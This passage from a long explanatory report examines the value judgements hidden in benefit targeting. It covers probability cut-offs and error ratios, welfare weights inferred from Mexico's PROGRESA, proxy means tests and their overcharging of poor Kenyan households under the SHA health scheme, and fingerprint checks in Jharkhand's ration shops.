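Kohn's formulas show how this would work for a benefit. Suppose k is 4, a home visit gives the wrong answer for one in ten people, whether or not they are entitled, and the cost of each visit counts as a tenth of the harm of a wrongful inclusion. The expected harm is then 4p from refusing, 1 − p from paying, and 0.3p + 0.2 from visiting first. Visiting is best when p is between about 5% and 62%. In the invented programme, the agency would visit the 250 people who score between 30 and 50, pay those below and refuse those above. If visits are slow or humiliating,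 that harm should be added to their cost, which narrows the range.

### Reading a cut-off backwards

The formula also works in reverse. Rearranging it gives the error ratio that would justify a given cut-off t:

k = (1 − t) ÷ t

An agency that wants to be 90% certain before it pays has a cut-off of 0.9, so k is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. This means it treats a wrongful inclusion as nine times worse than a wrongful exclusion. Officials may well describe requiring 90% certainty as ordinary care with public money, but they would probably find the nine-to-one ratio harder to defend.

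A fraud model usually estimates the probability that a claim is false, so the rule has to be reversed. With a k of 4, the agency should stop a payment only if it is at least 80% sure that the claimant is not entitled. If it stops payments at 50%, it is using a k of 1.

A cut-off of 0.5 is common because much software uses it by default. Dominitz and Manski call this a convention without a clear principle behind it. It makes sense if the two errors are equally bad and the model is correct, but they find that people who use it in other circumstances generally don't justify it. In a benefit system, a cut-off of 0.5 treats one wrongful exclusion as being as bad as one wrongful inclusion. None of the arguments in the previous section led to that ratio as a general rule, and a developer who keeps the default may not realise that it weighs the two errors against each other.

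Choosing a different cut-off does not solve the problem if nobody explains the choice. Dominitz and Manski's main example is breast cancer. US guidelines recommend annual surveillance for a healthy woman whose predicted risk over five years is below 0.017, and some form of preventive treatment if it is higher. That cut-off implies that a missed case is about 58 times worse than unnecessary treatment. This may be reasonable, but Dominitz and Manski could not find the rationale in the documentation, and they think it curious that the cut-off is the same for women of different ages and states of health. Advice on colorectal cancer screening does vary with age, because older patients face more complications and are more likely to die of something else first.

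Training a model for accuracy has the same effect as a default of 0.5, because accuracy gives wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions equal weight. In the invented programme, cut-offs of 30, 40 and 50 classify 89%, 88% and 77% of applicants correctly. A developer who picks the most accurate cut-off will choose 30, which excludes 40% of entitled people. Refusing everybody would be 80% accurate, so it would score higher than the cut-off of 50, even though 50 reaches 92% of entitled people.

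In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) show that standard machine-learning training, which treats everyone as gaining equally from a correct prediction, can produce arbitrarily bad results for welfare when people's gains differ. They propose giving more weight in training to people with more at stake, identified through an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy. The weighting could be useful to a benefit agency, but the auction would be a poor fit because the applicants who most need a correct decision have the least money to bid with.

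An agency that wants a k other than 1 can therefore change either the training or the cut-off, but it has to keep track of which it changed. Suppose a developer counts every entitled applicant in the training data four times. Someone with a true 20% chance of being entitled, or odds of one to four, now appears to have even odds. A cut-off of 0.5 on the new scale is then the same as 0.2 on the old one, and k is 4. If a colleague also lowers the cut-off to 0.2, intending the same k of 4, k becomes 16. An auditor who sees only the cut-off cannot tell which k the system uses. Elkan, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, advised training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, which also makes the value judgement easier to find.

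Developers often avoid the question by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a model separates two groups across all possible cut-offs but doesn't by itself help anyone choose one. The curve can help. Anyone who also has the share of applicants who are entitled and a value for k can find the best point on it, and the earlier comparison of the three score cut-offs used essentially this method. Dominitz and Manski therefore seem to overstate the problem when they say they know of no coherent way to use the curve in choosing a cut-off.

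### When the number of places is fixed

Many programmes cannot pay everyone who passes a cut-off, because the budget covers a fixed number of people. The formula then no longer determines who gets paid. Suppose there are N places and E entitled applicants, and the agency gives c of the places to entitled people. It makes E − c wrongful exclusions and N − c wrongful inclusions. Giving one more of the N places to an entitled person reduces both by one.

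Suppose a programme fills N places, there are E entitled applicants, and c of them are paid. If a wrongful exclusion is k times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, total harm is k × (E − c) + (N − c), which falls as c rises whatever the value of k. An official who thinks exclusion is nine times as bad and one who thinks the two errors are equally bad should therefore both rank applicants by their probability of being entitled and pay from the top until the places run out. They can still disagree about how many places there should be.

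The size of the budget implies a range for k. With 240 places, the invented programme pays the group in which 44% are entitled and stops before the group in which 15% are, which is right for any k between 1.25 and 5.7. With 150 places, it would stop after the group in which 80% are entitled, which is right only if k is between 0.25 and 1.25. A ministry that cuts the programme from 240 places to 150 therefore refuses the same applicants as an unlimited programme run by people who think wrongful exclusion is at most slightly worse than wrongful inclusion. The ministry may have a legitimate reason for the cut, such as needing the money for hospitals, but that is a judgement about the value of public money, and the screening staff did not make it.

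A fixed budget also raises the question of whether to spend the next sum on better predictions or on more places. The prediction-access ratio, which compares the two, comes from Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*. In the simplest version of the model, people gain different amounts from a service and the planner wants the largest total gain. The ratio is then

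√(share of the variation in gains that the model explains) ÷ share of the population served

If a model explains 15% of the variation and the programme serves 10% of people, the ratio is about 0.39 ÷ 0.1, or 3.9. Expanding the programme is then the better investment unless it costs more than about four times as much as a comparable improvement in prediction. The case for expansion is stronger when places are scarcer. Perdomo limits the result to services that help most recipients, planners who know their costs, and prediction problems that fit the paper's model.

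Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues adapted the ratio to programmes meant to find the worst-off, and applied it to records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long they would be out of work, and tested the model on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in the length of unemployment, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany.

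If the employment office screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells of unemployment, it would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. Screening 25% would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, the office would need to screen roughly 40% of all jobseekers, which is about 25 percentage points more than the share who are long-term unemployed.

These figures let us calculate the k that each expansion requires. Going from 10% to 25% means about 2.6 unnecessary screenings for each additional long-term unemployed person found, and going from 25% to 40% means more than four.

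Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared their model with a decision tree that uses at most four questions about each person and fits on one sheet of paper. The tree explained slightly less of the variation and was 1% to 8% less successful at finding high-risk jobseekers. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to a jobseeker who asked why they had been passed over.

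### Inferring values from an actual allocation

Even when the number of places is fixed, an agency's ranking can favour some entitled people over others. A single error ratio cannot reflect this because it gives all entitled people equal weight. Economists can work out which households a ranking favours, but they need evidence of how much each household gains.

Suppose a cash transfer would help family A twice as much as family B. If a programme ranks B first, it must give B's welfare at least twice the weight of A's. If it ranks A first, it may give A's welfare more weight, or it may weight both families equally and send the money where it does the most good. A programme that ranks poor families first could even give more weight to the welfare of richer ones, if the poor gain enough from the transfer.

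Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, use this reasoning to estimate the weights that best fit a whole ranking. They first estimate how much each kind of household gains from the programme. They then describe the value of paying a household as

welfare weight × (the value of its gains in each outcome + a fixed value for receiving the transfer at all)

and search for the weights and values that make the observed ranking most likely, allowing for some random error.

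They applied the method to Mexico's PROGRESA cash transfers. The government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would start first, with 320 joining in 1998 and 186 in 2000, so the later villages show what would have happened without the money. On average, the transfers raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child, but had little effect on school attendance. Indigenous households gained more than others, especially in consumption.

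PROGRESA's poverty score ranked indigenous households well above others. If all households had gained equally from the programme, this ranking would have implied a welfare weight about 1.8 times as high for an indigenous household as for a similar non-indigenous household. Once Björkegren and colleagues accounted for indigenous households' larger gains, the relative weight fell to about 0.84. The ranking therefore favoured indigenous households less than their gains justified, but someone who looked only at the score could have wrongly accused the programme of favouritism.

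The change from 1.8 to below 1 depends partly on how the analyst values consumption. The main estimate uses the logarithm of consumption, so a peso counts for more in a poor household. When Björkegren and colleagues counted each peso equally, the weight on indigenous households was above 1 again, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the raw ranking exaggerated the preference for indigenous households than that the programme valued them less than other households.

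Other results were steadier. The ranking gave more weight to poorer or larger households, and about half as much weight to those whose head had finished middle school. The estimates attribute about 55% of the value of a transfer to the payment itself, 45% to the rise in consumption and less than 1% to health and schooling, although policy documents listed children's health and education among the programme's aims. Families decide how to spend the money, so the weight on each outcome measures how far the policy's valuation differs from the family's own. A weight near zero may therefore mean that the two agree, rather than that officials neglected children.

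Researchers can also compare the weights over time and with public opinion. A new poverty score in 2003 raised the implied weight on indigenous households to slightly above 1 and put less emphasis on low income. When the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023, the typical answers also slightly favoured indigenous households. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents the gap between the 1999 score and the survey as the sort of mismatch an audit could help a government correct.

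The researchers also asked whom the programme would have paid under different values. A policy designed only to improve schooling would have favoured richer and smaller households, while one designed only to raise consumption would have ranked indigenous households much higher. The choice of values mattered a great deal to families near the cut-off, but it would have barely changed the average results that evaluations usually report. Even the policy designed only to raise consumption would have increased average consumption by less than 2% compared with the actual programme.

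Inferring values in this way has serious limits. To separate a preference for certain households from a preference for certain results, the analyst must assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the policy gives that household. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials cared about one of these details, the estimates would be wrong. Similarly, if officials favoured families in distress that the analyst cannot see, and these families also spent more of the transfer on food, the analyst could mistake concern for the families for an interest in food.

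The estimates also depend on which outcomes the analyst includes. Leaving out an outcome, such as long-term savings, amounts to assuming that the programme had no effect on it or that the policy gave it no weight. The sample covered only poor villages, and only households with both a child aged five or under and one aged six to 16, so the weights may not describe how the programme would have ranked other Mexicans.

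The weights describe the ranking and may not match what anyone believed. PROGRESA's designers built their score to predict which households were poor, before the trial had shown who would gain most, so they could not have deliberately given indigenous households a lower weight relative to those gains. Similarly, an official who set a cut-off that implies a k of one ninth may never have thought about the ratio. In both cases, officials can use the calculation to decide whether they accept the implied weight or ratio, and if they don't, they have a reason to change the rule.

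VoxDev suggests that a local charity could audit a proposed policy without the government's permission and take the results to a public hearing. The charity would need good estimates of who gains and by how much, ideally from a randomised pilot, to audit the welfare weights in full. It could work out the error ratio implied by a cut-off with only the cut-off and a sample of thoroughly checked cases close to it.

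## Setting the cut-off of a poverty score

At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests to choose who gets social benefits, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Most residents of these countries have no payslip or tax record, so agencies predict how much each household consumes and pay those whose prediction falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is hard to set because the predictions are least accurate for the poorest households and usually overestimate their consumption.

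### Building the formula

Building a poverty score starts with a national household survey. Interviewers ask several thousand families what they eat, buy and own, and statisticians use the answers to estimate consumption per person. They then look for traits that correlate with consumption and that a visitor could check, such as the type of toilet, the number of children or whether the family owns a refrigerator. A typical scoring formula uses between 10 and 30 of these traits, according to *Targeting the Poorest* (Kidd and Wylde, 2011), a study for Australia's aid agency.

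A regression gives each trait a weight. The usual kind, ordinary least squares, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual consumption. Analysts normally predict the logarithm of consumption so that a few rich households do not dominate the result. Each trait then multiplies predicted consumption by a fixed factor. In an invented formula, a household with none of the listed traits scores 3,000 shillings per person a month. Electricity multiplies this by 1.25, a head of household who finished secondary school by 1.2, and each child by 0.88. A household with electricity, a head who finished secondary school and two children would score about 3,485.

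The agency then collects the same traits from everyone who applies and calculates their scores.

Analysts' choices, such as how to count children, can determine who counts as poor. Kidd and Wylde imagine a family of two adults and four children living on $1,200 a year in a country with a poverty line of $250 per person. If everyone counts equally, the family has $200 per person and is poor. If each child counts as half an adult, the family has the equivalent of four adults with $300 each and is not poor. When Kidd and Wylde switched between these two methods in real data, the overall error rates hardly changed, but the switch changed how 8% to 12% of households in the target groups were treated in Rwanda and Indonesia, and more than 16% in Bangladesh.

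### Why the poorest look better off than they are

A family's consumption also depends on things the form leaves out, such as debts, illness or a job lost last month. The formula in effect treats every family as average in these respects. But the poorest families tend to have bad luck as well as the traits of poor households, so they consume less than other families with the same type of roof and level of schooling.

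The size of this error depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, then on average

predicted distance from the mean = R-squared × actual distance from the mean

With an R-squared of 0.46, the formula places a household that is two standard deviations below the mean only 0.92 standard deviations below it, on average. If one standard deviation of log consumption is 0.6, the household consumes about 30% of what a typical household does, but the formula predicts about 58%, nearly twice the true figure. This is regression towards the mean, and it also makes rich households look poorer than they are.

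Because the predictions bunch in the middle, the formula puts fewer people below the poverty line than are actually poor. If 20% of people are poor and R-squared is 0.46, it puts only about 11% below the line. An agency that uses the poverty line as its cut-off will therefore run a much smaller programme than it intended. It can avoid this by paying the 20% of people with the lowest scores.

Some of the apparent error comes from the survey. A family that forgets to report half its meals will look extremely poor in the data, and the formula's higher prediction may be closer to the truth. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, tested this in five African countries by averaging each household's consumption over two survey rounds. Most of the accuracy measures improved, but not by enough to change the paper's conclusions.

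### How many poor households the formulas miss

Kidd and Wylde applied proxy means tests to survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The formulas' R-squared ranged from 0.37 in Indonesia to 0.57 in Sri Lanka. They compared the poorest 10% or 20% of households by actual consumption with the same number of households chosen by the formula, so the exclusion and inclusion error rates are equal. The formulas missed 44% to 55% of the poorest fifth and 57% to 71% of the poorest tenth. These figures include only design errors, not implementation errors such as misreported assets or missed visits.

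The formulas look better when compared with chance. A lottery would miss 80% of the poorest fifth if the programme covered a fifth of the population, and 90% of the poorest tenth if it covered a tenth. The formulas found two to three times as many of the poorest fifth as a lottery would, and three to four times as many of the poorest tenth. Relative to a lottery, a small programme therefore gains more from the formula than a large one, even though its error rate is higher.

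Brown and colleagues tested several methods on surveys from nine African countries. They set the poverty line so that 20% of people were poor, and used that line as the cut-off. On average, the ordinary formula missed 81% of poor people, and 48% of those it selected were not poor. In Mali, the only household it classed as poor was not poor. The 2018 journal version has somewhat lower averages, 72% and 37%, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025).

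The working paper's averages can be turned into approximate counts for a population of 1,000 with 200 poor people:

| Method | Poor people selected | Others selected | Extra others per extra poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, paying everyone predicted to be below the poverty line | 39 | 36 | |
| Ordinary regression, paying the lowest-scoring 20% | 99 | 101 | 1.1 |
| Quantile regression, paying everyone predicted to be below the line | 162 | 258 | 2.5 |
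| Regression on poor households only, paying everyone predicted to be below the line | 199 | 710 | 12 |

The last column compares each row with the one above and can be read as an error ratio. Someone who thinks a wrongful exclusion is twice as bad as a wrongful inclusion would choose the second row, and someone who thinks it four times as bad would choose the third. The cut-off in the last row reaches nearly every poor person, but only by selecting about nine people in ten.

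Quantile regression estimates a chosen point in the range of consumption instead of the average. At the 20% quantile, it estimates the level that a fifth of households with a given set of traits fall below. If that level is under the poverty line, at least a fifth of those households are poor. Paying every household whose estimate is under the line is therefore the same as paying every household with at least a 20% chance of being poor, which corresponds to a k of 4.

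Brown and colleagues set the quantile equal to the poverty rate. This is convenient, but it implies a k of 4 where 20% of people are poor and only 1.5 where 40% are, and it is hard to see why an exclusion should matter less in a poorer country. A designer who has already chosen k can set the quantile at 1 ÷ (1 + k), as with a probability cut-off.

The quantile method did not rank households better than the ordinary method. When Brown and colleagues made both select exactly 20% of people, each missed about 51% of the poor. The quantile method reaches more poor people because it lowers the predictions, which has much the same effect as raising the cut-off on an ordinary score. An agency that already has an ordinary formula could therefore get most of the benefit by raising its cut-off.

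### When a less accurate test reduces poverty more

A formula can miss fewer poor people and still help them less when the budget is fixed, as the Tanzanian data showed. *Accuracy and Poverty Impacts of Proxy Means-Tested Transfers* (Klasen and Lange, 2015) found that proxy means tests identified poor households badly in Bolivian data when the programme was small, and that the share of poor households reached rose quickly as it grew. But in simulations with equal payments to everyone selected, very narrow targeting reduced poverty the most.

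A programme that misses more poor households can still give the poor more money in total. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households are poor and the budget is 100,000. A programme for the 100 households with the lowest scores might miss 70% of poor households, but it would pay 1,000 to each of the 60 it reached, or 60,000 in total. Expanding the programme to 300 households might cut the share missed to 30%, but each payment would fall to 333, so the 140 poor households reached would get about 46,700 in total. The smaller programme's advantage shrinks once payments are large enough to lift people well above the poverty line, and the 140 poor households it leaves out get nothing.

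Brown and colleagues compared the formulas with much simpler schemes. They gave each country a budget equal to the total shortfall of its poor, which would have ended poverty if the government had known exactly what everyone consumed. The average poverty rate started at 20%. It fell to 17.1% with an equal payment to everyone, 17.0% with a payment for up to three children per household, 16.3% with the ordinary proxy means test, and 15.5% with the quantile version. In a third of the countries, the ordinary test did worse than paying everyone equally.

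The formulas look better when measured by how far people fall below the poverty line. The equal payment closed about 20% of the average shortfall, the ordinary test 27% and the quantile version 35%. An agency would have to weigh this advantage against the cost of visiting every household, which the simulation leaves out.

The strongest recent evidence for proxies comes from *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), which uses surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. It estimates that payments based on observable traits could cut the extreme poverty rate in these countries from 13% to 1% for $211 billion a year. That is four times the cost with perfect information, but only 19% of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line.

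The 19% figure slightly overstates the saving from targeting, because a universal income at the poverty line would reduce poverty below 1%. Targeted payments would cost 57% as much as a universal payment just large enough to bring each country's poverty rate down to 1%. That is still a large saving, but it varies widely between countries. Targeting saves the most where few people are poor, while in some of the poorest countries paying everyone costs little more.

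These results conflict less with those of Brown and colleagues than they seem to. The 2026 study allows much larger budgets and varies the payment with the household's traits. It also finds that current transfers are too small to lift more than a few households out of poverty, however well governments choose the recipients.

### Kenya's health insurance premiums

Kenya uses a proxy means test to set the price of health insurance. In 2023, parliament replaced the old National Health Insurance Fund with the Social Health Authority (SHA), which requires workers without formal jobs to pay 2.75% of their household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. More than 80% of workers have no formal job, and few of them have any record of their income, so SHA predicts it from 43 variables, including the material of the roof and whether the family owns a radio. A household that SHA overcharges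 may go without cover, so overcharging is a form of wrongful exclusion.

Reporters from Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian rebuilt the formula and published the results in May 2026. SHA had ignored their request for information until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to reply, and then disclosed the variables and the type of regression, but not the weights. The survey behind the formula covers about 17,000 households. Lighthouse Reports estimated the weights from 80% of them, with separate formulas for towns and rural areas, and tested the predictions on the rest.

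The formula's R-squared was 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in rural areas, which is normal for a proxy means test. It predicted living standards correctly for 16% of the poorest households and overestimated them for 80%. It underestimated them for more than 60% of the richest. It scored 39% of households in the poorest two-fifths as too well off to belong to that group, and did the same for more than half of those in the poorest quarter.

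Lighthouse Reports describes an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. Under the formula, they would pay more than two and a half times the correct premium, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and he once did a year of vocational training. Households with these traits consume more on average, so the formula is more likely to miss poor families that have them. Poor households that had electricity, had mostly female members or were in richer counties were also wrongly excluded more often than other poor households.

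The rebuilt formula may differ from the real one, since SHA could have adjusted its predictions without disclosing it. People also fill in SHA's form themselves and may understate what they own, which would lower their premiums. But the pattern of errors is what regression towards the mean would produce, so the real formula probably has the same pattern unless SHA deliberately corrected for it.

#### Whose errors to correct

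*Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026), the main report of the investigation, describes a formula that was bound to overestimate the means of the poorest households and underestimate those of the richest. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy advising the health ministry, says the government knew it had to choose. He says the designers could try to assess poor households correctly and undercharge more rich ones, or assess rich households correctly and overcharge more poor ones. The government chose the second option.

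Khaoya's reason was that a rich person who pays too little "will never own up", while a poor person who pays too much has an incentive to appeal. This is an argument for a low k, because it implies that overcharging is temporary and undercharging is permanent. The argument holds only if overcharged people do appeal and get an answer before they need a doctor.

The rebuilt formula is an ordinary regression, which would overcharge the poorest even if nobody had asked it to favour accuracy among the rich. The reconstruction therefore does not confirm Khaoya's account, though that account would explain why officials left the problem alone. Raising more money may also have been a motive. An engineer who helped build the model told the reporters that the government asked for a version with "a higher yield", according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that carried the investigation.

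#### The consultants' warning

Just before the launch in October 2024, the consultancy IDinsight told the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income households and too few from the poorest areas, and Kenya had been through several economic shocks since the interviews. IDinsight considered the model "highly likely to miscalculate" premiums without new data.

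Because no new national survey was available, IDinsight proposed using one model to sort households into low, middle and high incomes, then others to place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would override some predictions, for example by moving every household whose head was retired or out of work into a band of 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

Accounts differ on whether this helped. IDinsight, which had collected some survey data of its own, reported a slight overall gain and a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households, but did not guarantee an improvement at launch. When Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the changes and tested them on the 2021 survey, the share of households in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%, and more low-income households were overcharged. Both results could be right, because changes suited to Kenya in 2024 might do worse on the older data that IDinsight had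 criticised. SHA may not have adopted the changes at all. More than a year after the launch, it told the reporters that it was still using the original formula.

#### The authority's defence

SHA replied that the old fund was worse for the poor, because informal workers paid a flat fee that could reach 5% of their income while some high earners paid 0.17%. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that, by SHA's figures, the new system assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less, with 45% between 300 and 500 and 47% between 501 and 850. The government pays the premiums of households it identifies as destitute, others can pay in instalments, and anyone can ask for a review.

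The criticism of the old flat fee is fair, but the 92% figure doesn't rebut the accusation, because it shows only that most premiums are low in shillings, not that each household can afford its own. A formula whose predictions bunch in the middle would produce this kind of narrow range. A household that lives on 10,000 shillings a month should pay the minimum of 300. If SHA charges it 650, it pays 6.5% of its income, more than the 5% that SHA objected to under the old flat fee of 500.

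A monthly premium of 650 shillings can also become a large bill when a year's worth is due at once. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living near a Nairobi landfill, broke her leg and needed an operation. The Elephant reports that the hospital told her to pay 7,800 shillings, a full year's premium. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and waited a week for surgery.

President William Ruto said in November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans were registered with SHA, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). Only 5 million pay premiums, Kahenda reports in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*. Overcharging alone cannot explain the gap, because some people may not pay because they are healthy or distrust the scheme.

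*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) was withdrawn at its authors' request in May 2026, so its exclusion figure should not be used as evidence. The paper used a machine-learning method to choose the variables for a Kenyan poverty formula. Its abstract reported that only 2.7% would be excluded when targeting the poorest quarter, far below any figure in the studies above.

### What a designer can change

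The simplest change is to cover more people. Kidd and Wylde show that errors fall steadily as programmes grow. In their data, getting errors below 30% would require covering at least the poorest 35% to 50% of the population. Many of the extra recipients would still be badly off. In Bangladesh, most of the people wrongly included in a programme for the poorest 20% were in the next-poorest 20%.

A designer also has to decide what the formula should minimise. In ordinary regression, a mistake about a rich household counts as much as the same mistake about a poor one. Minimising the number of poor people favours households just below the poverty line over the poorest. Under that goal, $100 is better spent giving $10 each to ten households that are $10 below the line than giving it all to one that is $100 below. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* recommends minimising the total shortfall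 instead, which never gives a poorer household less than a better-off one. In its data, this also reduced the number of poor people at least as cheaply.

Varying payments with need works only if the designer plans for prediction errors. Brown and colleagues tried paying each household the gap between its predicted consumption and the poverty line. This hardly reduced poverty, because the ordinary formula predicted almost no large gaps. The 2026 study instead chose the payments directly to minimise the shortfall. Limiting this method to a single payment size raised the cost of reaching a 1% poverty rate by 39%.

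#### Fresher data and newer models

A poverty score can lose its advantage over equal payments to everyone when its data are old. Brown and colleagues used repeat surveys from five countries to choose recipients by scores that were one or two years old. The ordinary test then left 18.9% of people poor, compared with 16.1% with current scores and 17.0% with an equal payment to everyone. Real delays are often longer. For one widely used poverty scorecard, an average of 3.9 years passed between the survey and the release of the formula.

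Asking more questions helps a little. When Brown and colleagues nearly doubled the number of variables, the share of the poorest fifth that the formula missed fell from 51% to 46%. Newer statistical methods often bring similarly modest gains, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, and some reported gains come partly from a change of cut-off. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray's model reduced exclusion errors in Indonesia, but its inclusion error rate was about 43%, compared with 28% for the linear regression it replaced. It wrongly included roughly four more households for each additional poor household it reached. When they added the information about neighbouring districts that their model used to the linear regression, its exclusion errors did not fall.

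Phone records could replace some household visits. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* used 797 measures of how people in 535 Afghan households made calls, sent texts and bought phone credit. The model identified the poorest households nearly as well as survey data on assets or consumption, and combining all three worked best. But only 72% of the poorest households in the full survey owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others. The method stayed accurate when the programme treated households without phones as eligible, but did badly when the programme excluded them.

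#### Asking the community

Neighbours know things that a form does not record, such as who has just lost a job. In the Afghan programme, villagers first ranked households by wealth, and staff then visited those at the bottom to check for signs of extreme poverty, such as having no adult man with an income or sending children out to work. The formula trained on communities' choices in Burkina Faso and Indonesia is another way to combine local knowledge with standard household data.

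Community selection on its own is not clearly more accurate than a proxy means test. An older review of 8 proxy means tests and 14 community-based programmes found little difference between them. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray describe a comparison of nine programmes in the Sahel in which proxy means tests were better at identifying households with low consumption. Communities may also define poverty differently. But people can at least argue with a neighbour's decision. Kidd and Wylde report that some people in Mexico, Nicaragua and Peru could explain the results of proxy means tests only as luck or God's will.

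#### Paying everyone

A government can avoid using a score by paying everyone, or everyone in an easily checked group such as children or older people. *Exclusion by design* argues that only benefits of this kind, covering people at each stage of life, can reach everyone in poverty. They can still miss people who lack documents or never enrol, but they don't exclude anyone for owning an asset such as a radio.

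A household score also does not measure who goes hungry within the household. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) reports that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children in 30 African countries lived outside the poorest fifth of households. A programme covering only that fifth would exclude them even if its score ranked every household correctly.

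If 20% of people are poor, giving everyone the same amount costs five times as much as giving it only to the poor, before taxes recover any of it. The case for paying everyone is strongest where most people are poor, where poverty scores would be out of date, or where a missed payment does serious harm.

Kenya could also make only part of its support universal. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2022) recommends broad eligibility rules and a mixture of universal and targeted support. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that Ruto announced plans in July 2026 to replace means-tested university funding with a universal model, and that a senator urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance. But the senator wanted to restore the old fund, which charged a flat fee that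 took a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Removing the score would protect poor households only if taxpayers or better-off members covered more of the cost.

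## Deciding what happens when an identity check fails

A household that qualifies for a benefit can still go without it if no member can prove their identity on the day they collect it. Many programmes check identity with biometrics, such as fingerprint scans. The largest such system, India's Aadhaar, gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. An agency that uses biometrics has to decide how close a match to require and what staff should do when someone does not match. The rule for failed matches usually matters more, because it determines whether people lose their benefit when the software makes a mistake.

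### How close a match must be

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because people press harder or softer and scanners get dusty. The software therefore gives each comparison a similarity score and accepts any score above a match threshold. Accepting an impostor is a false match, and rejecting the right person is a false non-match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches.

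Suppose 10,000 people try to collect a food ration in one month, and 100 of them are impostors. Three invented thresholds might give these results:

| Match threshold | Genuine people rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 (0.5%) | 5 (5%) |
| Medium | 198 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| High | 495 (5%) | 0.1 (0.1%) |

Moving from the low threshold to the medium one stops four more impostors but rejects 148 more genuine people. If the shop turns away everyone who fails, the medium threshold makes sense only if one thinks a wrongful inclusion is at least 37 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. As with the cut-off formula, this ratio depends on the share of people turning up who are entitled, which here is 99%. Even at the medium threshold, 198 of the 297 people who fail are genuine, so a failed match is weak evidence of fraud.

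### How small failure rates add up

A failure rate of 2% sounds harmless, but people collect rations every month. If each month's result were independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be

1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%

In practice the results are not independent. Age and manual work wear down fingerprints, so someone whose finger the scanner cannot read in March will probably fail again in April. Among 10,000 genuine people, the same monthly rate of 2% could come from very different patterns:

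| Who fails | People who fail at least once a year | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 2% chance each month | about 2,150 | Nine in ten of them lose a single month |
| 300 people fail half the time, the rest 0.5% of the time | about 870 | The 300 lose six months each, on average |
| The same 200 people fail every month | 200 | All twelve months |

The monthly rate is not enough to tell these patterns apart, so an agency should also count how many people fail repeatedly. A family that misses one ration can perhaps borrow rice from a neighbour, but few neighbours will keep lending for a year.

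Letting people try again is least likely to help those whose fingerprints scan worst. Someone who fails 10% of scans will fail three in a row on 0.1% of visits, compared with 73% for someone who fails 90% of scans.

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops

The most detailed evidence on these checks comes from Jharkhand, a state in eastern India. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied the introduction of the checks in the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme. The programme sells grain to poor households through local ration shops at 80% to 90% below the market price. Shop dealers can profit by selling some of this grain on the open market. This is one form of leakage, the part of a benefit's disbursed value that does not reach the intended recipients.

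In August 2016, Jharkhand began giving ration dealers electronic devices with fingerprint scanners. Each household had to obtain an Aadhaar number for at least one member, link it to its ration card, and scan a finger at every purchase. After three failed scans, a customer could ask for a one-time password by text message, but rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people. The state provided no effective override (a permitted way to supply someone whose automated check has failed).

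The researchers worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the devices. The first 87 got them from August 2016 and the other 45 in April and May 2017. They also surveyed 3,840 households repeatedly and matched their answers to official records of the grain sent to each shop. Official records alone would show only that the government had sent less grain, not whether dealers or families had ended up with less.

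#### Authentication alone

In early 2017, about 20% of the value of the grain sent to the areas that got fingerprint devices later did not reach the cardholders. About 15% of households received nothing in a given month, but at most 3% of households on the list did not exist. Fingerprint checks are good at stopping people from collecting in a false name, which was a small part of the problem.

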